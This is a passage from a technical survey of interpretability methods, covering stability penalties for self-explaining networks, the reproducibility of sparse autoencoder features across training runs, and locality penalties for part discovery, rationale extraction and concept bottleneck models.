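Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, report a larger drop in accuracy, with SENN at roughly 97% on MNIST and their own method, ExpO, at 99%. They mention SENN's figure in passing and attribute the lower accuracy to its structure, not its penalty. Wang and colleagues measured 98.5% for SENN on the same dataset, which is closer to the original result. On this evidence, the penalty itself lowers accuracy by no more than about 0.4 points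 on an easy task.

ExpO works with any network because it doesn't need separate concepts or relevance scores. Its stability version randomly perturbs each training image by a small amount and penalises changes in the network's output. Plumb and colleagues object that SENN's penalty relies on derivatives, which describe only an infinitesimal neighbourhood and can differ greatly between nearby points. Sampling perturbations instead lets the designer choose how large a neighbourhood to smooth.

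They tested ExpO on saliency maps, which mark each pixel by how strongly the prediction responds to it. The average distance between the maps for an image and a perturbed copy fell from 6.94 to 0.0008, with no loss of accuracy. The size of this improvement is hard to interpret because a saliency map consists of derivatives. Flattening the model's output makes them all smaller, so the distance between two maps can fall even if their patterns still disagree. Rescaling the maps to the same overall magnitude before comparing them would remove this effect. The maps from the penalised model did look clearer, with more emphasis on particular pen strokes.

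### Attacks on the concept encoder

The freedom that SENN's penalty leaves to the encoder is a practical weakness, as Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019), in *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, demonstrated. They trained a SENN with 12 concepts on MNIST and searched for small changes to a digit that would give it the concept activations of a different digit without changing the prediction. For an image $x$ with label $y$ and a target image $x_t$ from another class, they minimised

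$$\|h(x^*) - h(x_t)\| + \lambda L_y(f(x^*), y)$$

over altered images $x^*$ in which no pixel had changed by more than 0.3. In one example, the altered image still looked like a 9 and the network still classified it as a 9, but its activations closely resembled those of a 2. Across the test set, the altered images typically came closer to an image of the wrong class than natural images come to their nearest neighbour in their own class.

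The relevance scores hardly changed during the attack. Zheng and colleagues had expected them to change with the activations and do not explain why they didn't. The relevance network may have been determining most of the prediction. It receives the image itself, so its scores could continue to favour "9" whatever the concepts were. If so, the concepts explained the prediction poorly even before the attack.

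They also attacked PrototypeDL, which classifies a digit by its distances to 15 learned prototypes. Its relevance scores are fixed after training, so $\hat L$ is zero for every image, the best possible result. Before the attack, one image of a 2 was 0.23 from the nearest prototype of a 2. Afterwards its nearest prototype was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, and the closest 2 was at 1.12. The network still predicted 2, so its explanation for that prediction was the image's similarity to a 0.

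Zheng and colleagues suggest training on such altered images or adding a Lipschitz condition to the encoder. The second proposal would close the gap in SENN's guarantee. If the relevance scores change by at most $L$ times the change in the activations, and the activations by at most $M$ times the change in the image, then

$$\|\theta(x) - \theta(x')\| \le L\,\|h(x) - h(x')\| \le LM\,\|x - x'\|$$

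A small $L$ guarantees little unless $M$ is also limited. With $L = 2$, an imperceptible change that moves the activations by 5 units could still move the relevance scores by 10.

### One meaning for each concept

An encoder can be perfectly steady under small changes and still have concepts that mean different things in different photographs. BotCL's individual consistency loss addresses this. It uses the same image features as the mutual distinctiveness penalty, but instead of comparing different concepts, it compares photographs with an above-average activation for the same concept. With one feature vector $v$ for each photograph, the loss is minus the average cosine similarity:

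$$L_{\text{con}} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{|H_i|(|H_i|-1)} \sum_{v \neq v' \in H_i} \cos(v, v')$$

Here $k$ is the number of concepts and $H_i$ is the set of vectors for concept $i$. Suppose concept 7 marks wing bars in two photographs and tail feathers in a third. The two wing-bar vectors might have a cosine of 0.9 with each other and 0.1 with the tail-feather vector, so the average over the three pairs would be 0.37. If the concept marked wing bars in all three photographs, the average would be about 0.9.

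Wang and colleagues give this loss a weight of only 0.01 by default. With 20 concepts, correcting concept 7 would lower the total loss by about 0.0003, so the mixture can remain if it helps classification even slightly. Larger weights made training fail. On photographs of birds and everyday objects, changing the weight hardly affected accuracy. The experiment had no true concepts for comparison, so it could not show whether the loss made the learned concepts more consistent. The photographs that most strongly activate each concept look alike, but this is partly because they were chosen as the strongest examples.

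The loss assumes that similar image features mean the same thing. This works for a concept such as "yellow head" but less well for "striped". Stripes on a wing and stripes on a tail may have quite different features, so the loss would favour splitting the concept in two.

### One concept for each meaning

Splitting is inconsistency in the other direction, with several concepts sharing a single meaning. The C2R penalty of Jin and colleagues discourages it in sparse autoencoders by making it costly for two features with similar directions to divide a meaning between them. It also reduces feature absorption, in which a general feature fails on examples that a more specific one has taken over. Besides the five-seed comparison on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Jin and colleagues measured absorption for other models, layers and training texts:

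| Setting | No penalty | OrtSAE | C2R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | 0.147 | 0.098 | 0.041 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 20 | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | 0.109 | 0.035 | 0.026 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, twice as much text | 0.215 | 0.106 | 0.065 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, more varied text | 0.192 | 0.063 | 0.040 |

C2R scored lower than OrtSAE in every row, which is stronger evidence for its advantage than the five-seed comparison. The Matryoshka autoencoder, which uses nested dictionaries, scored lower than C2R everywhere except on Qwen, which had little absorption to begin with.

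C2R also improved results on the practical task of removing a spurious correlation from a model by switching off the relevant features. It scored 0.105 (higher is better), compared with 0.035 for the same autoencoder without the penalty, 0.086 for OrtSAE and 0.117 for Matryoshka.

C2R can compare only examples that occur in the same batch. In the main experiments, each batch had 2,048 activation vectors and about 100 of the 65,536 features were active for each, so the average feature fired about three times per batch. If a rare concept occurs only once in a batch, the penalty is the same whichever of two features represents it, so nothing in that batch favours using the same feature next time. Jin and colleagues found no sign that absorption was worse for rare first letters such as Q and X than for common ones, but many features are probably much rarer than words beginning with Q.

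In their five-seed comparison, the average absorption score was similar from run to run. That could happen even if every run had learned a different set of features, so the comparison also doesn't show whether the features are repeatable.

### How many features reappear

To compare the features learned in two runs, researchers first have to match them, because feature 12 in one run has no particular connection with feature 12 in another. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one matching with the highest average cosine similarity. They matched the encoder vectors and the decoder vectors separately. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

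Two autoencoders with 32,768 features each, trained on Pythia 160M with the same text in the same order, shared only 42% of their features. For Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared 30%. Training more runs produced matches for more features, but slowly. With nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a given run still had no match in any of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active features per token reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it.

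Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied individual features by training 96 autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The results depended strongly on how the autoencoder enforced sparsity:

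| Autoencoder | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |

TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and sets the rest to zero, HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary for several such numbers at once, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature. The L1 penalty gives by far the most repeatable features but the worst reconstruction. More training did not eliminate unstable features in TopK, and their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. This percentage is not comparable with those Paulo and Belrose reported, because they used other models, larger dictionaries and a stricter matching rule.

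The unstable features mattered less on average. They fired on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Automatic descriptions of unstable features were also more likely to involve spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of those for stable features.

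### Different axes in the same space

Few of the unstable features reappeared individually, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that together they covered much the same directions in every run, so they were not simply noise. This resembles the rotation problem, in which bird size and light can be replaced by two mixtures that describe the same plane. Two runs may recover the same plane but with different axes.

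The researchers reproduced the effect with artificial data in 32 dimensions. Of 100 true features, 80 pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but a feature in the plane reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. When a feature is unstable, it might therefore be better to interpret the group of features around it. The experiment shows that this mechanism can produce instability, but not that it explains every unstable feature in a language model.

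Another remedy is to keep only the features that recur across training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well as an ordinary autoencoder. This method requires several runs but makes the dictionary more repeatable without changing the loss, although the further training made some features less stable again.

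### Archetypal dictionaries

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict the directions that an autoencoder can learn. They measure agreement between two dictionaries by pairing their concepts as closely as possible and averaging the cosine similarities. For TopK autoencoders on DINOv2, a large image model, the average was about 0.5 when only the seed changed. They interpret this as about half the concepts surviving and half being new, but the average would also be 0.5 if every concept's direction had rotated by 60 degrees. In one clear case, though, the second most important concept for "rabbit" had no counterpart in another run, where the closest concept had a cosine similarity of 0.58.

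In an ordinary autoencoder, a dictionary entry can point anywhere. An archetypal autoencoder builds its dictionary as

$$D = WA$$

where the rows of $A$ are activation vectors from real images, and each row of $W$ contains non-negative weights that add up to 1. Every entry is therefore a weighted average of real activations. If the data consisted only of the points $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, for example, all entries would lie on the line segment between them, and no run could choose $(-1, 0)$ or $(3, 2)$.

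Fel and colleagues report that this constraint raises stability to the level of older methods such as non-negative matrix factorisation, which reconstruct activations less well. A relaxed version lets entries move slightly outside the range of the data and matches the reconstruction of standard autoencoders. Some of the gain in agreement between runs may come from having fewer directions to choose from, since averages of the same data tend to be similar. It is therefore best to compare the similarity between runs with the similarity between different concepts in the same run.

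### The most important features can be the least repeatable

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked features by how much a language model's prediction loss rose when they set each one to zero. They found that the highest-ranked features were less likely to reappear in another run than features chosen at random. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

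The cause is a few extremely large activation values, which the model uses to direct attention to particular tokens. These massive activations can place up to 99.9% of the variance along one direction, the first principal component. A TopK autoencoder has to reconstruct that direction accurately but can do so in many ways.

Suppose the vector to reconstruct is $(10, 0, 0)$. One feature along $(1, 0, 0)$ with an activation of 10 can reconstruct it. Two features along $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $(0.6, -0.8, 0)$, each with an activation of 8.33, give the same result because their second components cancel. Another run might use $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, 0, -0.8)$. The cosine between a feature from one pair and a feature from the other is only 0.36, so no feature in one pair matches a feature in the other.

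The same example shows why such features seem important. Removing one feature of the pair leaves $(5, -6.67, 0)$, which is missing half of the main component and has a second component that no longer cancels. Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each feature outside the principal component and still saw 88–100% of the damage in four models. The high importance score therefore comes mostly from breaking a cancellation that the autoencoder introduced.

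TopK limits only the number of active features, so using one feature or two makes no difference here as long as both fit within the limit. An L1 penalty favors the single feature, because its activation is 10 while the pair's activations add up to 16.7. Of the 50 most important features in GPT-2, only 6.4% reappeared with plain TopK, but 94.9% did once Delisle and Tan added a small L1 penalty, and the autoencoder stayed almost exactly as sparse and accurate as before. A second remedy is to subtract the principal component before training and add it back afterwards. In the affected models, this raised the share of top features that reappeared from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. For an already trained autoencoder, leaving the few features that align with the component out of the ranking works about as well.

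These remedies mainly fix instability at the top of the ranking. Even after Delisle and Tan separated out the principal component, only 44–68% of features across the whole dictionary reappeared. The two Gemma models, in which that component accounts for less of the variance, did not have the problem to begin with.

The finding is compatible with that of Gerasimov and colleagues, who measured the average effect of features by removing random groups of them. Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and repeatability across all features. But the exception is at the top of the ranking, where people who use autoencoders often look first.

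### Repeatable but unreadable

Agreement between runs shows that the data and the training method favour a concept, but not that people can recognise it. Principal component analysis is an extreme case. It finds the directions in which the data vary most, and it returns the same directions every time it is run on the same data, apart from their signs, unless two directions have equal variance. Wang and colleagues applied it to their synthetic images of shapes and measured purity, which is high when a concept covers only one shape. With 15 concepts, principal component analysis scored 0.162 and BotCL scored 0.744.

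In another example, some of Delisle and Tan's autoencoders had a single feature closely aligned with the massive activations, and it reappeared in every run. The feature reflects how the model directs its attention, not anything a reader would find in the text.

Conversely, a readable concept may fail to reappear in another training run, so readability and repeatability need separate tests. Paulo and Belrose found that features shared between runs had better automatic descriptions on average, but there were exceptions. The description of one feature, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.865 out of 1, even though the feature's match in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any of the features were stable, yet their automatic descriptions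 could still score well.

### Constant solutions

Every stability requirement can be met trivially by something that never responds to its input. Suppose a SENN encoder gives every image the same activations $c$. Then $J_h$ is zero, and the stability penalty becomes $\|\nabla f\|$, which discourages changes in the prediction but does not constrain the concepts. Accuracy can remain high because the relevance network still receives the image. The Lipschitz test does detect the problem, since its denominator is zero while the relevance scores vary. In BotCL, the classifier receives only the activations, so constant activations would reduce its accuracy to chance.

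| What stays the same | Trivial solution | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance scores | One fixed set of weights for all images | The scores have zero variance; the encoder needs its own test |
| Activations under small changes | The same activations for every image | The activations have zero variance |
| A concept's meaning | A response to the sky in every photograph | Replacing the activation with its average barely changes the predictions |
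| Concepts across runs | Every dictionary entry is the average of the data | Concepts within a run are as similar as concepts across runs |

Fixed relevance scores are not a fault in themselves, since BotCL uses them by design. But they make stability depend on the encoder, as the attack on PrototypeDL showed.

Mikriukov and colleagues measure a concept's stability by multiplying the average cosine between its vectors from repeated fits by the F1 score for telling it apart from other concepts. A vector that is identical every time but has an F1 score of 0.3 gets 0.3, so consistency alone cannot produce a good result. The F1 score requires concept labels, but a designer without them can report each concept's stability together with the variance of its activation and the drop in accuracy when that activation is replaced by its average.

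## Locality: tying each concept to one part of the input

A concept can differ from all the others and reappear in every training run, yet still respond to the whole input. Concept 13 of the bird classifier, for example, responds to the bird, the branch and the sky together, and a text concept can draw on an entire review. Locality penalties push each concept towards a limited region of an image or a short span of text, so that a reader can identify which part of the input it responds to. "Local" has a different meaning in SENN's stability penalty, which encourages the model to be locally linear, meaning linear for similar inputs.

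Image networks suit locality penalties because they preserve spatial information until late in the computation. They turn an image into a grid of cells, each with its own feature vector, and a concept has a value in every cell. These values form the concept's map. Most locality penalties act on this map, but they define "local" differently.

### Three measures on four cells

For a map of four cells in a row, dividing each value by the total gives shares $a_1, \dots, a_4$ that add up to 1. One measure of spread is the entropy, $-\sum_i a_i \log_2 a_i$. A second is the spatial variance, the average squared distance from the map's centre. A third is the total variation, $\sum_i |a_{i+1} - a_i|$, which adds up the jumps between neighbouring cells.

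| Shares | Entropy (bits) | Spatial variance | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 0, 0, 0.5 | 1 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2 | 1.25 | 0 |

Entropy does not depend on where the active cells are. Two equally active cells have an entropy of 1 bit whether they touch or lie at opposite ends of the map, so an entropy penalty concentrates activity in a few cells without encouraging those cells to be adjacent. Variance distinguishes the two cases, but it penalizes the distant pair more than a map that covers everything. This is a drawback for a concept such as "wing" when the photograph shows two wings.

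Total variation is the most permissive penalty. It also gives the touching pair a better score here, but only because that pair is at the end of the row and so has one border instead of two. It gives the uniform map a perfect score, so on its own it would not penalize a concept that covers the whole image.

### Part templates

*Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) modifies ordinary image networks to make each filter in the top layers respond to one part of one kind of object, without part labels. A filter is a pattern detector that the network applies at every position. Its map $x$ is an $n \times n$ grid of non-negative activations.

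For each cell $\mu$ there is a template $T_\mu$, which describes the ideal map when the part is at that cell:

$$t_{ij} = \tau \cdot \max\!\left(1 - \frac{4d}{n},\, -1\right)$$

Here $d$ is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from $\mu$, and $\tau$ is a small positive constant. On a 14-by-14 map, the template is positive up to three steps from its peak, turns negative at four and reaches its minimum at seven. Another template, $T^-$, is negative everywhere and describes the ideal map for an image without the part.

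When the network processes an image, it finds the filter's most active cell, multiplies the filter's activation map by the template that peaks at that cell, and sets negative results to zero. This removes activations four or more steps from the peak, a hard limit that is separate from the loss.

The loss is minus the mutual information between maps and templates, which is the amount that a map reveals about which template applies:

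$$L_f = -\sum_{x,\,T} p(x, T)\,\big[\log p(x|T) - \log p(x)\big], \qquad p(x|T) = \frac{1}{Z_T}\exp\Big(\sum_{ij} x_{ij}\, t_{ij}\Big)$$

The constant $Z_T$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the settings in the paper, all $n^2 + 1$ templates are equally likely beforehand. Writing $T^+$ for the positive templates as a group and $H$ for entropy, the researchers split the loss into

$$L_f = -H(T) + H(\{T^-, T^+\}\,|\,X) + \sum_x p(T^+, x)\, H(T^+\,|\,X = x)$$

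The first term is constant. The second ties the filter to a category, because it is low when the map clearly shows whether the image belongs to that category. The third ties the filter to a place, because it is low when the map clearly matches one positive template better than the others.

During training, the filter's category is the one that activates it most on average. The loss pulls the map towards the template for its most active cell on images of that category, and towards $T^-$ on all other images.

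The place term is an entropy over templates, so contiguity has to come from the templates. Each template is negative far from its peak, so a second activation peak there worsens the fit. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019), a later version of the work, says these negative values ensure that each filter has at most one significant peak.

### How well the filters found parts

Zhang, Wu and Zhu tested four networks on animal photographs with annotated parts. They measured how well each filter's most active regions matched a part using intersection over union (IoU), the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover. A filter's part interpretability is the fraction of images in which its IoU with its best-matching part exceeds 0.2. Location instability is how much the distance between the filter's peak and fixed landmarks such as the head varies, as a fraction of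 the image's diagonal. Each cell of the table lists the ordinary network first and the interpretable one second.

| Network | Part interpretability, six animals | Location instability, birds | Accuracy, birds or not (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 0.150 → 0.070 | 95.59 → 95.35 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 0.148 → 0.065 | 97.34 → 96.03 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 0.148 → 0.073 | 97.24 → 95.82 |
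| VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 0.137 → 0.076 | 98.91 → 96.51 |

Instability roughly halved, while accuracy on birds fell by up to 2.4 points. But accuracy rose when networks had to tell several animals apart, for example from 81.9% to 88.0% for VGG-M on six animals. The researchers suggest that clearer filters early in training made later learning easier.

Some of the gain in part interpretability comes directly from the masking, because the evaluation used the masked maps. The score also uses each filter's best-matching part, even if other filters match the same one, and in practice they mostly matched heads. The researchers left out residual networks because the shortcuts between layers tend to mix the patterns of several filters in one map.

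The category term is the more serious limitation for concept learning because it discourages a yellow-head filter from responding to two species with yellow heads, and short explanations depend on such shared concepts. The researchers list filters for shared parts as future work.

### Compact parts shared between classes

Unsupervised part discovery lets classes share parts. In *PDiscoNet* (van der Klis, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023), each cell divides itself among $K$ parts and a background:

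$$a_{ij}^k = \frac{\exp(-\|z_{ij} - p^k\|^2)}{\sum_{l=1}^{K+1} \exp(-\|z_{ij} - p^l\|^2)}$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the cell's feature vector and $p^k$ is a learned prototype for part $k$. If a cell's squared distance is 1 from the head prototype, 3 from the wing prototype and very large from the others, the model assigns 88% of the cell to the head and 12% to the wing. It then combines the features belonging to each part, computes species scores from each part separately, and averages the scores. During training it sometimes drops whole parts, so it cannot rely on the head alone.

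Class labels are the only supervision. Four penalties shape the maps:

- The concentration loss is the spatial variance of each part's map, vertical plus horizontal, averaged over the parts.
- The orthogonality loss is the familiar cosine penalty on the features of different parts.
- The equivariance loss shifts, rotates or rescales the photograph and requires the maps to move with it.
- The presence loss penalises a part that appears nowhere in a batch.

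Van der Klis and colleagues tested the model by comparing its parts with annotated ones, using normalised mutual information (NMI) and the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which measure agreement between groupings. Both reach 100 for a perfect match, and the ARI is about 0 for a random one. With 16 parts on CUB, the NMI was 56.9 and the ARI was 38.1. The model's accuracy was 87.5%, compared with 85.4% for an ordinary network trained in the same setting.

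Concentration contributed less to the NMI on CUB than equivariance or orthogonality did. Removing concentration lowered the NMI to 52.4, whereas removing equivariance lowered it to 40.2 and removing orthogonality lowered it to 36.1. On PartImageNet, which mixes birds, snakes, cars and other objects, concentration raised the NMI from 19.7 to 27.1 but lowered accuracy from 90.3% to 88.6%. The presence loss mattered most there, since the NMI was only 12.2 without it. The researchers think this loss stops a single prototype from dominating and detecting whole objects.

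### Relaxing the demand for compact parts

A bird usually has one head in one place, but a plant can have several flowers and a long, thin stem. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2024), in *PDiscoFormer*, therefore replaced the concentration loss with total variation:

$$L_{\text{tv}} = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{k=1}^{K+1}\sum_{ij} |\nabla a_{ij}^k|$$

The gradient $\nabla a_{ij}^k$ is the change in part $k$'s map from one cell to the next, and $HW$ is the number of cells. A part can now have any size or shape and consist of several pieces, as long as its borders are short.

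PDiscoFormer also starts from DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels, and keeps most of it frozen. To separate the effect of the transformer from that of the method, Aniraj and colleagues gave PDiscoNet the same one:

| Dataset and number of parts | Measure | PDiscoNet | PDiscoNet with transformer | PDiscoFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 16 | NMI | 56.9 | 68.6 | 73.4 |
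| | ARI | 38.1 | 43.4 | 55.8 |
| | Accuracy (%) | 87.5 | 84.0 | 88.7 |
| PartImageNet, 25 | NMI | 32.4 | 28.2 | 44.7 |
| | ARI | 10.7 | 50.4 | 59.3 |
| | Accuracy (%) | 89.0 | 90.3 | 90.8 |
| Flowers, 2 | IoU with the whole flower (%) | 19.0 | 4.9 | 73.6 |
| | Accuracy (%) | 77.5 | 92.8 | 99.6 |

The flower photographs have no part annotations, so the IoU shows only whether the parts together cover the flower. PDiscoNet with the transformer identified 92.8% of the flowers even though its parts barely overlapped them, so accuracy is a poor guide to where the parts are.

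When Aniraj and colleagues removed the total variation loss from PDiscoFormer, the ARI on PartImageNet fell from 59.3 to 25.4. On CUB it fell only from 55.8 to 51.8, but accuracy dropped from 88.7% to 80.2%. The model clearly depends on the loss, but it is harder to say whether total variation is better than compactness, because PDiscoFormer differs from PDiscoNet in several other ways.

One of the additions is an entropy loss, which is different from the entropy of the four cells. It measures how a single cell is divided among the parts, and it is zero when every cell belongs to exactly one part, even if that part fills the image. Total variation would not penalize such a part either. The presence loss and a background loss together rule it out. The background loss assumes that every photograph contains some background, most likely near the edges. Without this loss, the model treated the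 background as one of the object's parts.

The looser penalty also lets the model combine separate body parts into one concept. With only four parts on CUB, the model put beaks and legs into the same part. Total variation penalises this only slightly, because both regions are small and have short borders. A reader can see where such a concept is but may be unable to name it. The approach also depends on the pretrained transformer. Aniraj and colleagues found that an ordinary convolutional network could not fully benefit from the new losses, and they argue that such networks need a strong assumption about shape to produce consistent parts.

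### Regions instead of patches

Prototype models such as ProtoPNet impose locality by design, since they compare each prototype with patches of fixed size. Alehdaghi, Bhattacharya and colleagues, in *Beyond Patches*, object that such patches fail to capture larger regions as a whole, and that very small ones contain too little context to be interpretable. Their model, PCMNet, which they presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, learns its regions with PDiscoNet's part discovery, but replaces the orthogonality loss with

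$$L_{\text{mcc}} = \sum_{p=1}^{K}\Big( \big[\,|f_p - c_p| - 0.3\,\big]_+ + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{q \neq p} \big[\,1.5 - |c_p - c_q|\,\big]_+ \Big)$$

where $f_p$ is the feature vector of part $p$ in an image, $c_p$ is the part's prototype and $[\cdot]_+$ sets negative values to zero. A feature vector can lie up to 0.3 from its prototype at no cost, which leaves room for differences between classes. Prototypes less than 1.5 apart incur a penalty. PCMNet then clusters the features of each part within each class, so the part "light" can yield the concepts "square light" and "round light".

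On CUB, PCMNet reached 85.1% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for ProtoPNet and 85.3% for ProtoViT, a transformer-based prototype model. Removing the three most important concepts lowered PCMNet's accuracy by 64.9 points, but most of that drop is due to the clustering step. The new part loss alone raised the drop from 4.9 to 8.9 points. When Alehdaghi and colleagues hid 30% of the image around the most active concept, PCMNet was 7.2 points more accurate than the patch-based models, so it seems able to use other parts instead. None of these measures compares PCMNet's regions with annotated ones.

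PCMNet also passes features from outside its parts directly to the classifier to preserve details that belong to no shared part. The sparsity penalty covers only the weights on the concepts, so no penalty limits the classifier's use of these extra features. An explanation that lists only the local concepts may therefore be incomplete. Retraining the classifier without the extra features would show how much the explanation leaves out.

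### Spans of text

The same problem is simpler in text, because words form a single sequence. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) trains one network to select words and another to make the prediction from them. The selection, called a rationale, must be short and lead to nearly the same prediction as the full text. The paper assumes that a short rationale is interpretable and focuses on preserving the prediction.

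Let $m_i$ be 1 if the model selects word $i$ and 0 otherwise. According to *SPECTRA* (2021), a common choice of penalty is an L1 norm combined with a "fused lasso":

$$\lambda_1 \sum_i |m_i| + \lambda_2 \sum_i |m_i - m_{i-1}|$$

The second sum is total variation in one dimension. Selecting four consecutive words in the middle of a review switches the selection on and off once, which gives a sum of 2. Selecting four scattered words switches it on and off four times, which gives 8. The first sum is 4 in both cases, so it controls only how many words are selected.

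*An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (2020) reports that penalising rationale length with a norm seems to increase sparsity at the expense of accuracy, and instead keeps the selection close to a chosen density. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) also uses a target length, with a separate term for continuity. SPECTRA sets a hard budget, which *CREST* (2023) describes as at most $\lceil Bn \rceil$ of $n$ words. With $B = 0.1$, the rationale for a 184-word review can have up to 19 words.

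ConRAT, the beer-review model, is stricter and gives each concept one unbroken span of fixed length. Antognini and Faltings first tried flexible spans with continuity penalties, but the results were much worse. They suspect that a single label per review was too weak a signal for the model to learn under so many constraints. A fixed length is easier to learn but has to suit the text. When they shortened the spans from 20 words to 10, the share of selected words that human annotators had also marked hardly changed (precision went from 50.0% to 48.1%), but the share of marked words that the spans covered fell by more than half (recall went from 42.0% to 20.1%).

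One advantage of these models over the image models is that they mask the text itself, so the predictor never receives the words outside the chosen span. But the network that chooses the span reads the whole text, and its choice can carry information about the rest. For example, it could select the word "the" from the first sentence of good reviews and from the last sentence of bad ones, and a predictor that received the word's position could then tell the two apart.

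### When a small map hides a distant source

Image models usually apply the mask to features deep in the network, where each cell already contains information from a large area of the image. Suppose a concept's map is entirely on cell 1 of the four, but earlier layers have computed that cell's feature as $x_1 + 2x_4$, where $x_1$ and $x_4$ are the image brightness at cells 1 and 4. The map's entropy is zero, but a change at cell 4 affects the concept twice as much as the same change at cell 1, so a heat map drawn over the photograph would highlight the wrong place.

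Van der Klis and colleagues acknowledge that in PDiscoNet, information from the background or a neighbouring part can leak into a part's features. Transformers are no less prone to this leakage, because each cell can exchange information with all the others in every layer. A locality penalty on the map therefore limits where the concept appears, but only experiments on the pixels can show what it depends on.

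### Tests on models with concept labels

The most direct experiments of this kind used models trained on concept labels. Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, define a concept's local region $\mathcal{L}_j(x)$ as a smallest set of input features that fully determines it. They then search for changes outside that region which alter the model's prediction $g_j$ for the concept as much as possible:

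$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\; \max_{x'}\; |g_j(x') - g_j(x)| \qquad \text{where } x' = x \text{ on } \mathcal{L}_j(x)$$

The average is 0 if nothing outside the region matters and 1 if outside changes can completely reverse every prediction. In the synthetic images, each position held a triangle or a square, independently of the others, so one shape could not help predict another. Networks with seven layers predicted every concept correctly, but their average was above 0.9. Depth seemed to be the cause, since the result held when the researchers fixed the number of parameters or the area each cell could draw on. Neither weight decay nor training on altered images brought the average below 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

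These searches can produce very unnatural images, so Raman and colleagues also blacked out parts of real photographs. On CUB, covering the relevant part of the bird changed the concept predictions by 0.113 on average, compared with 0.107 for an unrelated part. The model could still predict the colour of a covered tail, presumably from the rest of the bird. On COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, the gap was larger (0.144 for relevant parts and 0.095 for unrelated ones).

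On the synthetic images, a newer model that represents each concept as a vector reduced the worst-case score from 1.00 to 0.72, but it barely distinguished between relevant and irrelevant regions. Covering relevant regions changed its predictions by 0.380 and covering irrelevant ones changed them by 0.355, compared with 0.500 and 0.052 for the ordinary model. Raman and colleagues consider such models a promising remedy, but these figures are less encouraging. More varied training data helped more, since predictions for the same concept varied less from image to image when the training images contained more combinations of concepts.

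These models were all trained with concept labels, yet they still relied on the wrong parts of the input. There is little reason to expect models without concept labels to do better unless a penalty or the architecture constrains which parts each concept uses. This evidence is indirect, though, because CUB labels concepts by species, even when the relevant part is hidden in the image, and those labels may themselves teach a model to infer hidden parts.

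### A locality penalty with concept labels

*SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which also trains on concept labels, tries to repair the fault. It computes a map for every concept as part of its prediction and adds an entropy loss to make the maps sparse. As written, the formula takes the entropy across concepts at each position, as PDiscoFormer does across parts, so this loss would not penalize one concept for dominating every position.

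Zhang, Cheng and colleagues tested SL-CBM against an earlier model called CSS on RIVAL-10, which has outlines for 18 visual attributes. SL-CBM's concept maps overlapped slightly less with the outlines (an IoU of 16.2% against 17.1%), but more of the area they highlighted was correct (44.6% against 39.3%). Its maps were therefore more precise but missed more of the attribute, which is a narrower result than the paper's claim that SL-CBM surpasses other methods in locality. The comparison is uneven because the maps for CSS came from Grad-CAM, a method that estimates the important regions after training. Larger entropy weights eventually made SL-CBM's maps too sparse for the model to learn well.

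Some evidence suggests that better localisation is useful in practice. Replacing predicted concepts with the correct ones on CUB improved SL-CBM's performance but worsened that of the two methods it was compared with.

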